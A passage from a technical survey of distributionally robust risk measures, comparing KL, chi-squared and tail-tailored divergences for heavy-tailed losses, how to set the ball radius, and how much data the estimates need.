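If P and Q have densities p(x) and q(x), the KL divergence is the expected value under Q of log q(X) − log p(X). Kruse and colleagues assume that Q has finite entropy, which makes the first part finite. The divergence is then finite exactly when the average of −log p(X) under Q is finite. This gives a simple test for what a KL ball contains:

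- Around an exponential loss, −log p(x) grows like x, so Q needs only a finite mean.
- Around a normal loss, it grows like x², so Q needs a finite second moment.
- Around a log-normal loss, it grows like (log x)², so Q needs only a finite average of (log X)². A distribution with tail 1/x passes the test and has an infinite mean.

A KL ball around a standard exponential loss contains power-law distributions at every radius. Yet the largest mean in the ball of radius 0.1 is 1.52, and another exponential attains it. To be in the ball, a power-law distribution must have so little probability in its tail that the tail barely affects the mean. Heavy tails affect extreme quantiles more. The 99.9% quantile of the standard exponential is 6.9. The highest 99.9% quantile is about 11.5 in the chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 and about 108 in the KL ball of the same radius.

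This distinction helps explain a result that seems to contradict the theorem. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) reports a finding by Blanchet and Murthy that KL sets around exponential, Weibull and Pareto distributions contain distributions whose tails decay so slowly that worst-case expected costs might be infinite. For an exponential loss, the worst-case expected cost is finite if the cost is the loss itself and infinite if the cost is the loss squared.

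Bounding each tail probability separately can also make the worst-case mean look infinite. In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) study, for each x, the highest probability of exceeding x under any distribution in the set. For a KL ball around an exponential distribution, this bound falls like ε/x. A distribution with that tail would have an infinite mean, but no distribution in the ball attains the bound at every x.

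Polynomial divergences, whose f grows like x^k for some k > 1, are much stricter than Kullback-Leibler. Around a normal loss, a chi-squared ball (k = 2) contains normal distributions only if their variance is less than double the loss's, and it contains nothing with exponential or power-law tails. Around a Pareto loss with exponent 3, it contains power laws with exponents above 1.5. CVaR is the limit of this family as k grows. It caps the weights, so its worst-case distribution has the same kind of tail as the data.

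Kruse and colleagues conclude that KL suits light-tailed reference distributions and polynomial divergences suit power laws. For log-normal and similar losses, they find KL too permissive and polynomial divergences too restrictive. They therefore construct divergences whose f grows at a rate between x log x and the powers of x, so that the ball contains roughly the alternatives with a finite moment of a chosen order. In their example, a Weibull model fitted to the severity of solar particle events has infinite risk under KL but finite risk under the new divergence.

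The argument above uses the divergence of Q from P. With the arguments reversed, each unit of probability moved into the tail adds only a bounded amount to the divergence, however rare the target is. A later section covers that version and the size of the ball. The section on language models applies the same construction, moving a little probability far into the tail, to heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward.

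### Keeping the worst case in line with the tail

Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, measures how much a ball inflates estimates of extreme risk. He studies how the largest CVaR over the ball grows as β shrinks, where β = 1 − α is the share of worst losses that CVaR averages. He proves that if the data have a power-law tail, or a tail like exp(−a^γ) with γ below 1, every KL ball contains a distribution with an infinite mean, so the worst-case CVaR is infinite.

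For polynomial divergences, how much the worst case raises a high quantile of the loss depends on the tail of the data. A chi-squared ball can raise the probability of a rare event from t to about √(εt), so an event with probability β²/ε under the data can have probability of about β in the worst case. For an exponential loss, the level exceeded with probability β²/ε is log(ε/β²), and its ratio to the original level, log(1/β), approaches 2 as β goes to 0. Deo shows that for tails like exp(−a^γ), the limiting ratio is (k/(k − 1))^(1/γ) regardless of the radius. Under chi-squared, where k = 2, this is 2 for an exponential loss and about 1.41 for a normal one.

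For power laws, no fixed factor is enough, because squaring β roughly squares the loss level. So for the Pareto loss with exponent 3, a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 raises the 99.9% quantile from 10 to about 47, and the quantile at a tail probability of one in a million from 100 to about 4,600. Deo proves that the logarithm of the worst-case CVaR grows k/(k − 1) times as fast as the logarithm of the original if the worst case is finite. Balls based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, can produce tails even further from those of the data. Birghila and colleagues find that the worst-case tail exponent in such a ball depends on the chosen metric, not on the tail exponent of the reference distribution.

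Deo's remedy changes both the centre of the ball and the divergence. The centre follows the data up to a high quantile that still has enough observations above it. Beyond that, it follows a fitted curve, either a power law or a tail like exp(−a^γ), with the exponent estimated from the largest losses. The divergence uses f(x) = exp(x − 1) − x, which grows faster than any power. At a weight of 10, this f is about 8,093, compared with 81 for chi-squared and 14 for KL.

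This roughly reverses the KL case. The weights now have to be light-tailed, and the losses can have almost any tail with a finite mean. Deo gives the conjugate as (1 + y) log(1 + y) for y > −1 and infinity otherwise, which is correct when negative weights are allowed. With nonnegative weights, the conjugate equals −1/e for y below 1/e − 1, so his formula can overstate the worst case but not understate it.

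He calls the resulting sets *rate-preserving*. For tails like exp(−a^γ), the ratio of the worst-case CVaR to the true one tends to 1 as β shrinks, uniformly over a range of radii and cut-off points. For power laws, only the ratio of their logarithms is guaranteed to tend to 1, so the worst-case CVaR can still grow to many times the true one. Both results also hold for estimates from data if the estimated exponent converges to the true one, even when β is so small that the sample contains few or no losses that extreme.

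Deo's simulations, with a radius of 0.1 and β = 0.01, show the effect of each change. Each entry is the worst-case CVaR divided by the true CVaR.

| Method | Power-law tail, exponent 3 | Tail exp(−a^1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted tail, Deo's divergence | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Fitted tail, chi-squared | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Normal distribution, chi-squared | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The figure of 1.1 is partly luck, because taking the worst case over the ball happens to offset an underestimate. In that simulation, the fitted tail starts at the 90% quantile, and its formula gives a CVaR of only about 63% of the true value before the worst case is taken.

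Deo disagrees with Kruse and colleagues about whether a ball should include heavier types of tail than the fitted one. Kruse and colleagues argue that it should, because a limited sample rarely shows which type of heavy tail the data have. Deo excludes heavier tails and relies on the fitted exponent, which avoids the inflation when the fit is good but gives little protection when the true tail is heavier. The choice depends on whether there are enough large losses to estimate the exponent.

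## How can a chosen tail be turned into a risk measure?

Fröhlich and Williamson also reverse the previous section's approach, which started from KL and found which losses it can handle. They let the user choose a tail, such as that of an exponential or a Pareto distribution, and derive an f whose risk measure suits it. To get from the tail to f, they use a function of one variable that gives the risk assigned to the simplest kind of rare loss.

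### The risk of a rare event

The *fundamental function* φ of a risk measure gives the risk φ(t) of a loss that is 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. All the risk measures in this section depend only on the distribution of the loss, so every event of probability t gives the same φ(t). If the risk measure is a worst case over a set of distributions, φ(t) is the highest probability that any of them gives to the event that the loss is 1.

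The average has φ(t) = t, and the maximum loss has φ(t) = 1 for every t above 0. All other coherent measures lie between them. Model B from the first section loses 100 with probability 0.01, so its risk is 100φ(0.01). The table there also gives φ(0.01), which is about 0.081 for KL at radius 0.1.

The fundamental function limits how heavy the tail of a loss can be. Let X*(t) be the level that X exceeds with probability t, which amounts to reading the quantiles from the top down. A nonnegative loss is at least X*(t) on a share t of the cases, so monotonicity and positive homogeneity give R(X) ≥ φ(t)X*(t), or

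X*(t) ≤ R(X)/φ(t).

For the average, this is Markov's inequality. If all we know about a model is that its average loss is 2, it could lose 200 on 1% of cases, or 2 million on one case in a million. If its KL risk at radius 0.1 is 2, those losses could be at most about 25 and 170. Fröhlich and Williamson derive a general tail bound of this type, with Chebyshev's inequality and an exponential bound as special cases. They call 1/φ(t) the *envelope function* because it is the largest value X*(t) can take among losses with a risk of at most 1.

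The weights are bounded in a similar way. The fraction t of cases with the highest weights has probability at most φ(t) under Q, so the lowest weight among them is at most φ(t)/t.

### From a reference tail to φ

The user picks a reference distribution Y and decides whether its quantiles Y*(t) should bound the losses or the weights. To bound the losses, the user sets φ(t) = 1/Y*(t), and to bound the weights, φ(t) = t·Y*(t). A heavier reference tail makes the risk measure more lenient if it bounds the losses, but stricter if it bounds the weights.

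The Pareto distribution with exponent 1, for which Y*(t) = 1/t, has the heaviest tail allowed and shows this most clearly. It gives φ(t) = t, the fundamental function of the average, when used as a bound on losses, and φ(t) = 1, that of the maximum loss, when used as a bound on weights.

*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) takes a similar approach to Rényi divergences, which are built from powers of the weight dQ/dP. These divergences depend on P and Q only through the probability, under P, that the weight exceeds each level r. The paper therefore proposes choosing that tail directly to suit the user's kind of stress test.

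Some reference distributions don't work. φ must increase with t, because a loss on a larger event cannot be less risky. φ(t)/t must decrease with t. Suppose a distribution makes an event of probability s as likely as possible. For t < s, the fraction t/s of the event with the highest weights has at least a fraction t/s of the event's worst-case probability, so φ(t) ≥ (t/s)φ(s). Whether Y bounds the losses or the weights, one of these conditions holds automatically and the other requires t·Y*(t) to increase with t.

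The exponential distribution fails this test. Its quantiles are Y*(t) = log(1/t), and t log(1/t) increases only up to t = 1/e, or about 0.37, then falls to 0 at t = 1. Also, log(1/t) is below 1 for t above 1/e, so using it as a bound on weights would exclude even the unweighted data, where every weight is 1. Shifting the distribution up by 1 solves both problems. The product t(1 + log(1/t)) increases up to t = 1, where it equals 1, and the tail decays at the same rate as before.

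Parts of the theory also require φ to be concave, and the conditions above don't guarantee this. One can then replace φ with the smallest concave function above it, which is never more than twice as large.

### From φ to f

Suppose Y bounds the weights. We want an increasing convex function Φ such that the condition E[Φ(W)] ≤ 1 allows weights up to Y*(t) on an event of probability t. The highest weight w comes from setting all the other weights to 0, which leaves tΦ(w) = 1, so w = Φ⁻¹(1/t). Setting this equal to Y*(t) and writing x for 1/t gives

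Φ⁻¹(x) = Y*(1/x) for x ≥ 1.

For weights below Φ⁻¹(1), any convex completion works, because small weights don't affect the tail. To turn Φ into a divergence, Fröhlich and Williamson set f(x) = Φ(x) − Φ(1) for x ≥ 1 and f(x) = 0 below. This f is *one-sided*, meaning it penalizes only weights above 1.

For a Pareto reference with exponent p, Y*(t) = t^(−1/p), so Φ(x) = x^p. When p = 2, subtracting 1 gives x² − 1, which grows like the chi-squared penalty. For the shifted exponential, Φ⁻¹(x) = 1 + log x, so Φ(x) = exp(x − 1), which grows at the same rate as Deo's divergence.

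If Y bounds the losses instead, the same formula gives the conjugate g, with g⁻¹(x) = Y*(1/x). Fröhlich and Williamson obtain KL this way by replacing 1 + log(1/t) with log(1 + 1/t); the two differ by at most a factor of 2. Then g⁻¹(x) = log(1 + x) and g(y) = exp(y) − 1, the KL conjugate from the second section.

We can use this to handle a loss that KL cannot. The squared Laplace errors from the previous section are an example, with quantiles that grow like the square of log(1/t). A suitable reference is Y*(t) = (1 + ½ log(1/t))², for which t·Y*(t) increases. Solving for g gives

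g(y) = exp(2√y − 2) for y ≥ 1,

with g(y) = y between 0 and 1, and g(y) = 0 for negative y. Putting this g into the dual formula gives a coherent risk measure that is finite for these losses at every radius. The corresponding f grows like x(log x)²/4. It therefore lies between KL and the powers of x, where Kruse and colleagues also looked for suitable divergences.

The table compares one-sided divergences at ε = 1. Their fundamental function is φ(t) = t·f⁻¹(ε/t), capped at 1. The listed f applies to weights of at least 1, and the losses are nonnegative.

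| Divergence | f(x) | Weights W | Losses with finite risk | φ(0.01) | φ(10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, level 0.2 | 0 up to 1.25, then infinite | bounded | finite mean | 0.0125 | 0.0000013 |
| Exponential growth | exp(x − 1) − 1 | subexponential | E[X log X] finite | 0.056 | 0.000015 |
| Cubic | x³ − 1 | finite third moment | finite moment of order 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |
| Chi-squared | (x − 1)² | finite variance | finite variance | 0.11 | 0.001 |
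| Squared-Laplace tail | grows like x(log x)²/4 | E[W(log W)²] finite | tail like exp(−c√a) or lighter | 0.17 | 0.024 |
| KL | x log x − x + 1 | E[W log W] finite | subexponential | 0.38 | 0.096 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the weights become less constrained and the conditions on the losses become stricter. For a power p, the losses need a finite moment of order q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The values of φ(10⁻⁶) follow the same order, but the cubic and exponential rows are reversed at t = 0.01 because the growth of f determines only what happens to sufficiently rare events.

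The conditions on the weights are necessary but not always sufficient. For example, if the divergence function grows exponentially, weights that follow a standard exponential distribution have infinite divergence, because E exp(W) is infinite. Mixing the weighted and unweighted data equally makes the divergence finite.

The reference distribution may itself violate the condition it was used to construct. For example, a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 has infinite variance, even though the weights it leads to have finite variance. This can happen because the reference distribution's quantile function is the lowest curve above the quantile functions of all the allowed weights, and no single set of weights follows that curve at every t.

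### Orlicz norms and what equivalence means

The set of weights with E[Φ(W)] ≤ 1 is the unit ball of a norm. The *Luxemburg norm* of W is the smallest c for which E[Φ(W/c)] ≤ 1. The largest value of E[XW] over nonnegative weights in this ball is the *Orlicz norm* of a nonnegative loss X. Unlike a divergence risk measure, it doesn't require the weights to average 1. For a one-sided f at ε = 1, it equals

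inf over λ > 0 of λ(1 + E g(X/λ)),

which is the dual formula with μ fixed at 0. Norms treat gains and losses alike, so Fröhlich and Williamson define an asymmetric version V(X), which they call the *Orlicz regret measure*. The divergence risk measure is the smallest value of c + V(X − c) over all constants c. Subtracting the constant before evaluating the loss, and adding it back afterwards, is what makes the result translation equivariant.

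This connection lets us use a large body of mathematics, most of which holds only up to *equivalence*. Two risk measures are equivalent if, for every nonnegative loss, each is at most a constant times the other. They are then finite for the same losses. The bound from Dommel and Pichler in the previous section implies that changing the radius gives an equivalent measure. Replacing a two-sided f with its one-sided version also gives an equivalent measure. We can therefore ignore the radius and concentrate on the shape of f.

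Equivalent risk measures are not interchangeable in practice, because the constants relating them can be large. The bound allows the risks at radii 0.01 and 1 to differ by a factor of 100. CVaR at every level below 1 is equivalent to the average, yet model B has an average loss of 1 and a CVaR of 100 at level 0.99. According to a bound by Dommel and Pichler, replacing KL with its one-sided version at radius 0.1 could multiply the risk by 11, although for model B the risk only rises from about 8.1 to 8.2.

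On a finite sample, all of these measures are equivalent. Every coherent measure lies between the average loss and the maximum, and the maximum of n nonnegative losses is at most n times their average, so any two of the measures differ by at most a factor of n. Equivalence shows which tails a measure can handle as the sample grows, but not how it ranks two models on the data at hand.

### Many risk measures share one φ

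φ gives the highest probability of each event, which the theory of imprecise probability calls a *coherent upper probability*. The event probabilities of a single distribution determine all its expectations, but different sets of distributions can have the same φ and different worst-case averages.

φ is enough to compute a worst-case quantile. The highest probability of a loss above a is φ(P(X > a)), so the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile of the data at a higher level. *Lambda Value-at-Risk under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2025) states this result for sets defined by f-divergences. With a KL ball of radius 0.1, for example, the worst-case 95% quantile is about the 99.7% quantile of the data.

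The most pessimistic measure with a given concave φ is the *spectral risk measure*, the largest average loss over all distributions that give each event A a probability of at most φ(P(A)). In a sample of n losses, the k-th largest gets probability φ(k/n) − φ((k − 1)/n), which depends only on its rank, and the risk is the weighted average. Spectral measures have a long history in insurance and finance, where they are also called distortion risk measures. Applying one to the absolute value of X gives the *Lorentz norm*.

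The most optimistic norm with the same φ is the *Marcinkiewicz norm*, the largest value over t of φ(t) times the average of the worst share t of the losses. It isn't translation equivariant, so Fröhlich and Williamson use a modified version from their earlier work. For each t, this version spreads probability φ(t) evenly over the worst share t of the losses and the remaining 1 − φ(t) evenly over the rest. The risk is the highest resulting average loss over all t. This modified version is the smallest coherent measure with the given φ, and a divergence risk measure with the same φ lies between it and the spectral measure.

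Fröhlich and Williamson illustrate the two extremes with φ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)², the probability that at least one of two independent draws lands in an event of probability t. The spectral measure is then the expected value of the larger of two independent losses, known as MaxVar. The smallest measure is the expected value of max(X, E[X]), which raises every loss below the mean to the mean. It comes from insurance, where it is called the Dutch premium principle. Both measures equal 2.9 for the ten-loss sample from the second section. They agree for any loss that takes only two values, because φ alone determines its risk. For a standard exponential loss, MaxVar is 1.5 and the Dutch measure is about 1.37.

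That gap is small because this φ never allows a weight above 2. Steeper fundamental functions give larger gaps. The table compares the three measures that share the φ obtained from the two-sided chi-squared divergence at radius 0.1.

| Loss | Smallest measure | Chi-squared | Spectral measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Standard exponential | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 2.08 |
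| Tail like 1/(a log a)² | finite | finite | infinite |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 2.63 | infinite | infinite |

φ alone doesn't fully determine which losses have finite risk. For KL, the divergence measure is equivalent to the smallest measure, but the spectral measure is much stricter. It is infinite even for a standard exponential loss, because KL's φ(t) falls only like ε/log(1/t) as t goes to 0. When the divergence function grows exponentially, the divergence measure is instead equivalent to the spectral measure, which has φ(t) = t(1 + log(1/t)) and is the average of CVaR over all levels from 0 to 1.

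### Which of the three to use

Fröhlich and Williamson decline to recommend any of the three, and they note that nobody had yet compared them quantitatively on practical problems. Their remarks mostly concern convenience:

- The smallest measure is easy to compute, but they see little motivation for using it in practice.
- Spectral measures have independent justifications in economics, insurance and philosophy. They are harder to compute, since the weight of each loss depends on its rank among all the others.
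- A divergence measure needs only the dual formula, which takes a single line of code in a framework such as PyTorch.

The comparison above gives another reason to prefer divergence measures when φ is very steep. Someone who chooses KL's φ because their losses have exponential tails would get an infinite spectral risk for those losses. When φ has bounded slope, as MaxVar's does, the three measures stay within a constant factor of one another, so computation and interpretation matter more than the tail in choosing among them.

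Choosing Y determines φ only up to a constant, and changing the radius ε can affect the risk more than a moderate change in the tail does. At t = 0.01 and ε = 1, φ is 0.11 for one-sided chi-squared and 0.38 for one-sided KL. Reducing ε to 0.1 lowers the KL value to 0.08. The next section discusses a further constraint, the amount of data the estimate needs.

### When gains can offset losses

A risk measure can be very strict about heavy tails and still accept a position that could have a disastrous loss. In *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) call a risk measure *sensitive to large losses* if every loss X that can exceed 0 (gains are negative) has positive risk, and is therefore unacceptable, once it is multiplied by a large enough factor.

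CVaR, also called expected shortfall, fails this test. Suppose X is a loss of 1 with probability one in 10,000 and a gain of 1 otherwise. Its CVaR at level 0.95 is −0.996. Multiplying all outcomes by a million creates a possible loss of a million but lowers the CVaR to −996,000, so the position looks better. Herdegen and colleagues trace the failure to positive homogeneity, R(aX) = aR(X) for a > 0, which prevents scaling from changing the sign of the risk.

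The maximum loss is the only coherent measure that passes this test. If R(X) is below the maximum of X for some loss X, let c be a constant between the two. Then X − c can exceed 0, but its risk R(X) − c is negative, and so is the risk of any positive multiple of X − c. The KL measure therefore fails too, despite its sensitivity to the tail, and at radius 0.1 it gives the position above a risk of about −0.95. KL risk can be infinite for heavy tails and still be negative for a large but rare loss, because φ(t) still goes to 0 as the event becomes rarer.

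This is harmless for most supervised learning, where losses are nonnegative. Herdegen and colleagues show that CVaR is sensitive to large losses if the position has no gains, or more generally if its expected loss is at least 0. A quantile can fail even without gains, because it ignores any loss rarer than its level. The problem matters more in reinforcement learning, where large total rewards on most runs can offset a catastrophic run.

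One alternative, *utility-based shortfall risk*, uses an increasing convex function ℓ that is 0 for negative arguments and grows for positive ones. The risk of X is the smallest constant m such that E ℓ(X − m) ≤ 1, which is the smallest amount that must be subtracted from every loss to make the position acceptable. The same definition gives the entropic risk when ℓ(x) = exp(x/λ), although this function is also positive for negative arguments.

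Shortfall risk is convex and translation equivariant but not positively homogeneous. For the ten-loss sample and ℓ(x) = x² for positive x, the risk is about 7.84. If all the losses double, the risk more than doubles, to 18.84. The position above becomes unacceptable with this ℓ once its scale exceeds 100, and with the entropic risk at λ = 1 once its scale exceeds about 9.2.

The same tail construction works for shortfall risk, with ℓ in place of g. Fröhlich and Williamson show that shortfall risk is the worst case, over all reweightings, of the reweighted average loss minus a penalty, and that this penalty is an Orlicz norm of the weights. Choosing ℓ⁻¹(x) = Y*(1/x) therefore tailors the measure to Y, though at a fixed scale. For example, if ℓ grows like exp(x), shortfall risk is finite for an exponentially distributed loss with mean 0.5 but infinite for one with mean 1.

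Fröhlich and Williamson suggest shortfall risk for reinforcement learning, where Shen and colleagues applied it in 2014. They consider it unsuitable for standard supervised learning because it lacks positive homogeneity. Without that property, changing the units of the loss can reverse a ranking, as with the entropic risk in the second section.

### One divergence for risk and another for doubt

So far, a single f has represented both a dislike of large losses and doubt about the data distribution. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate divergence for each. The first, f₁, defines the risk measure, such as CVaR or the entropic risk. The second, f₂, defines a ball of distributions around the reference model, and the result is the highest value of the risk measure over that ball.

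Even a small ball can noticeably increase a risk measure that concentrates on the tail. In the ten-loss sample, a KL ball of radius 0.01 allows the probability of the large loss to rise from 10% to about 14.5%. The worst-case average is then 2.45, up from 2, and the worst-case CVaR at level 0.8 is 8.25, up from 6.

Duality again replaces the search over distributions with a minimisation over a few numbers, here λ and two constants. Jin and colleagues use it to find out when the result is finite. Let g₁ and g₂ be the conjugates of f₁ and f₂. The robust risk is finite exactly when there are constants θ₁ and θ₂ and a λ > 0 for which

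E g₂((g₁(X + θ₂) + θ₁)/λ)

is finite. (They count losses as negative, and this version reverses the sign.) The composition of g₂ and g₁ has to grow slowly enough for the tail of X. For CVaR, g₁ is linear for large losses, so the condition on the tail is the same as for a worst-case average. A KL ball therefore gives an infinite robust CVaR for log-normal losses. The Hellinger distance, where f(x) = (√x − 1)², gives an infinite value for every loss without an upper limit, as the variation distance does.

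The entropic risk needs more care because its g₁ is already exponential. Under a KL ball, g₂ is exponential too, so the expectation contains an exponential of an exponential. This is infinite even for a normally distributed loss, although the entropic risk and the KL risk of that loss are each finite. Under a chi-squared ball, the worst case for a normally distributed loss stays finite, because squaring an exponential only doubles its rate. For an exponentially distributed loss, the entropic risk at λ = 1 is finite if the mean is below 1, but because of this doubling, its worst case over a chi-squared ball is finite only if the mean is below one half, however small the radius.

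The choice of f₂ therefore depends on both the tail of the data and the risk measure. Jin and colleagues construct new divergences for combinations of the two that the standard divergences cannot handle. They also show how to infer f₁ and f₂ from a decision maker's answers to questions, which would let users specify their attitudes to risk and to doubt without choosing a reference tail. With this added flexibility, users have more settings to justify.

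## How large should the ball be, and what can a finite sample tell?

The right radius ε depends on the purpose of the ball. If sampling error is the only concern, ε can shrink as the data grow, but protecting a neglected subgroup requires a fixed and usually much larger ε. A fixed radius also makes the risk harder to estimate, and for KL this can take an enormous amount of data.

### A confidence bound on the average loss

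Suppose that future data come from the same P as the training data, so the only danger is that the sample average is too low by chance. For a large sample, the sample mean plus 1.645√(Var/n) exceeds the true average loss about 95% of the time. The chi-squared risk of the sample is the mean plus √(ε Var) when the radius ε is small, so setting ε to 1.645²/n, or about 2.7/n, gives the same bound. For KL, the radius is half as large. With 1,000 examples, the chi-squared radius is about 0.0027. The radius of 0.1 in the earlier tables would suit a sample of about 27.

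This works as long as the ball contains some distribution whose average loss is at least the true one, which it does with high probability. The ball need not contain P itself. Van Parys and Zwart (2026) point out in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* that a KL ball around a sample never contains a continuous distribution, however large the radius.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, turned this bound into a training method. Penalising the standard deviation directly, known as *variance regularisation*, generally gives a non-convex problem even when the loss is convex. The worst case over a small chi-squared ball is almost the same objective, and it stays convex. For losses with range M, they prove that the worst case exceeds the sample mean by at most √(ε Var) and at least √(ε Var) − Mε. With high probability the upper value is exact,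 if the sample is large enough for the loss's variance. (They include a factor of one half in the divergence and write the radius as ρ/n, so ε here is 2ρ/n.)

Their main guarantee concerns the true average loss of the trained model. With high probability, it is at most the lowest value that any model in the family achieves for

E[X] + 2√(ε Var(X)),

plus a term of order ε. If some model has both a low average loss and a low variance, the trained model comes within about 1/n of it, whereas general guarantees for ERM allow an error of order 1/√n. Duchi and Namkoong also construct a problem in which their method's error falls like (log n)/n and ERM's only like 1/√n.

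Variance regularisation helps when the models with steadier losses also have lower average losses, as a small example shows. One model always has a loss of 0.5. Another has a loss of 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, so it is slightly worse on average. On 1,000 examples, ERM picks the worse model about a quarter of the time. At ε = 2.7/n, the penalty adds about 0.026 to that model's score, and the learner picks it only about 1% of the time. But if the second model's probability of a loss is 0.49, it is the better model, and the learner wrongly rejects it about 84% of the time with the penalty, compared with about a quarter of the time under ERM.

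In three experiments, Duchi and Namkoong found that the robust method did better than ERM on harder problems with higher variance. In classification, it improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. They also point out that in classical estimation problems, where the model is correctly specified, the robust estimate has the lowest possible variance but a bias of order 1/√n, the same order as the sampling error.

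### Can this beat ERM in large samples?

*Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lam and Wang, 2026) studies this question for a broad class of methods, including DRO and ordinary regularisation. It compares methods by their expected excess risk, where excess risk is the gap between the chosen model's true average loss and the lowest attainable. A method improves on ERM *to first order* if the ratio of its expected excess risk to ERM's tends to a number below 1 as n grows.

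Lam and Wang show that a method's gain over ERM can stay non-negligible relative to ERM's error as n grows only if the method uses correct information about the problem beyond the sample. The information must also bear on the errors that ERM makes, and the method must use it at a strength that doesn't shrink with n. A radius of order 1/n does shrink, so any gain it brings becomes negligible. Duchi and Namkoong's example doesn't contradict this result, because it involves a difference in rate, which Lam and Wang's regularity assumptions rule out.

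Even with a fixed radius, the result depends on the loss and the data. According to Lam and Wang, chi-squared DRO can improve least-squares regression to first order if the data follow a Laplace distribution, but not if they are normal. For regression with absolute errors, it can give a first-order improvement with normal data but not with Laplace data. In both cases without a gain, ERM is already the maximum-likelihood estimator, so there is little to improve.

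All of this concerns the average loss under P. A method that never beats ERM on this average may still do better on the tail or on shifted data, which is the usual reason for choosing a fixed radius.

### Covering an unknown subgroup

Suppose a group makes up at least a share a of the data, and its average loss must stay low even though nobody knows which examples belong to it. Let P be the distribution of all the data and Q the distribution within the group. Because of the group's share, Q gives each case at most 1/a times its probability under P. CVaR at level 1 − a is the worst-case average loss over all distributions that satisfy this limit, so the group's average loss can't exceed it.

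The cap also explains the radii in the earlier comparison with CVaR. Because the capped weights W average 1, the KL divergence E[W log W] is at most log(1/a) and the chi-squared divergence E[W²] − 1 is at most 1/a − 1. A group made up of a fixed set of cases with share exactly a reaches both limits, so no smaller radius covers every possible group.

For a = 0.1, the radii are 2.30 for KL and 9 for chi-squared. These are the radii at which the worst case for the ten-loss sample puts all its probability on the largest loss. CVaR at level 0.9 does the same, because a tenth of that sample is one loss. In larger samples the three measures differ greatly. The last three columns give the highest probability each can put on one loss out of 1,000.

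| Smallest share a | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | CVaR | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 9 | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 99 | 10% | 32% | 75% |

A group with a tenth of the data has 100 members in this sample, yet the KL ball can put almost half of the probability on one of them. CVaR fits the purpose best because it allows exactly the distributions whose weights do not exceed the cap. But it also covers every group of that size, including the tenth of examples with the highest losses, which may have nothing in common except wrong labels.

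These radii assume that the future population could consist entirely of the group. If the group grows but doesn't become the whole population, a much smaller ball can be enough. For example, if its share rises from 10% to 30% while the distributions within and outside the group stay the same, the weights are 3 for members and about 0.78 for everyone else. The divergence is then 0.15 for KL and 0.44 for chi-squared. A rough idea of how far the mix could change is therefore more useful than the smallest group size alone. Neither calculation involves n, so collecting more data is no reason to reduce these radii.

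### Tuning the radius on held-out data

One can also train models with several values of ε and compare them on held-out data, but it is hard to make the comparison fair. A random held-out sample comes from the same distribution as the training data, so the average loss on it measures what ERM already tries to minimise. Comparing each model's robust risk at its own radius doesn't work either, because that risk rises with ε whether or not the model is better.

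The comparison needs one criterion for all the models, and data that differ from the training set in roughly the way future data might. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also by Duchi and Namkoong, recommends dividing the data into validation sets that deliberately differ. One can group examples by label or by the size of their loss, or use a separate dataset on groups that do worse than average. Variation within the existing data stands in for unknown future changes. The paper presents this as a heuristic and calls the right choice of f and ε an important open question.

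Each validation set also has to be large enough to distinguish between radii. With 50 examples and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so a three-point difference between two radii could easily be sampling noise. With 400 examples, the standard error is 2 points. If the criterion is the worst result over many small groups, it may mostly reflect which group had an unlucky sample.

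### Why the estimated risk tends to be too low

The usual estimate of a divergence risk treats the sample as though it were P. By the dual formula, this estimate is the minimum over λ and μ of an average over the sample. The minimising λ and μ are fitted to the losses in the sample, so the estimate is lower, on average, than the divergence risk under P. In general, the expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values.

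The bias is largest when the sample has only one loss. There is nothing to reweight, so the estimated risk is the loss itself, and its expected value is the plain average E[X]. With more data, the expected estimate rises towards R(X). For a standard exponential loss, CVaR at level 0.9 is 3.30. The expected estimate is 2.93 from ten losses and 3.26 from a hundred.

Training adds another downward bias, because the learner picks the model with the lowest estimated risk. Kuhn and colleagues list names for this effect from different fields, including "optimizer's curse", "optimization bias" and "overfitting". Because of both biases, the robust loss at the end of training isn't a safe upper limit on the robust loss under P at the same radius. The confidence bound above applies only to the average loss.

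### Does greater tail sensitivity require more data?

Fröhlich and Williamson conjectured that risk measures more sensitive to the tail are harder to estimate from a finite sample. They asked whether properties of the fundamental function φ could give the rate of convergence, and for bounded losses these properties largely do.

If a loss equals 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, a sample of size n consists entirely of zeros about 37% of the time. The true risk is φ(1/n), but no estimator can distinguish this sample from one drawn when the loss is always 0 and the risk is 0. The worst-case error of any estimator therefore can't shrink faster than φ(1/n), up to a constant. For the plain average, this bound is only 1/n, which is negligible next to the usual sampling error of order 1/√n.

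If f grows like x^k, the largest weight that a fixed radius allows on an event of probability t is proportional to t^(−1/k). Then φ(1/n) falls like n^(−1/k*), where k* = k/(k − 1). This is slower than 1/√n when k is below 2. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that training on the empirical robust loss achieves the slower of these two rates, up to logarithmic factors, and that no other method can improve on it by more than such factors.

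Li extends the analysis to general f and shows that his upper and lower bounds on the sample size match for KL, CVaR and the power family. The table combines these results.

| Divergence | Worst-case error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| f grows like x² or faster | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| f grows like x^1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| f grows like x^1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
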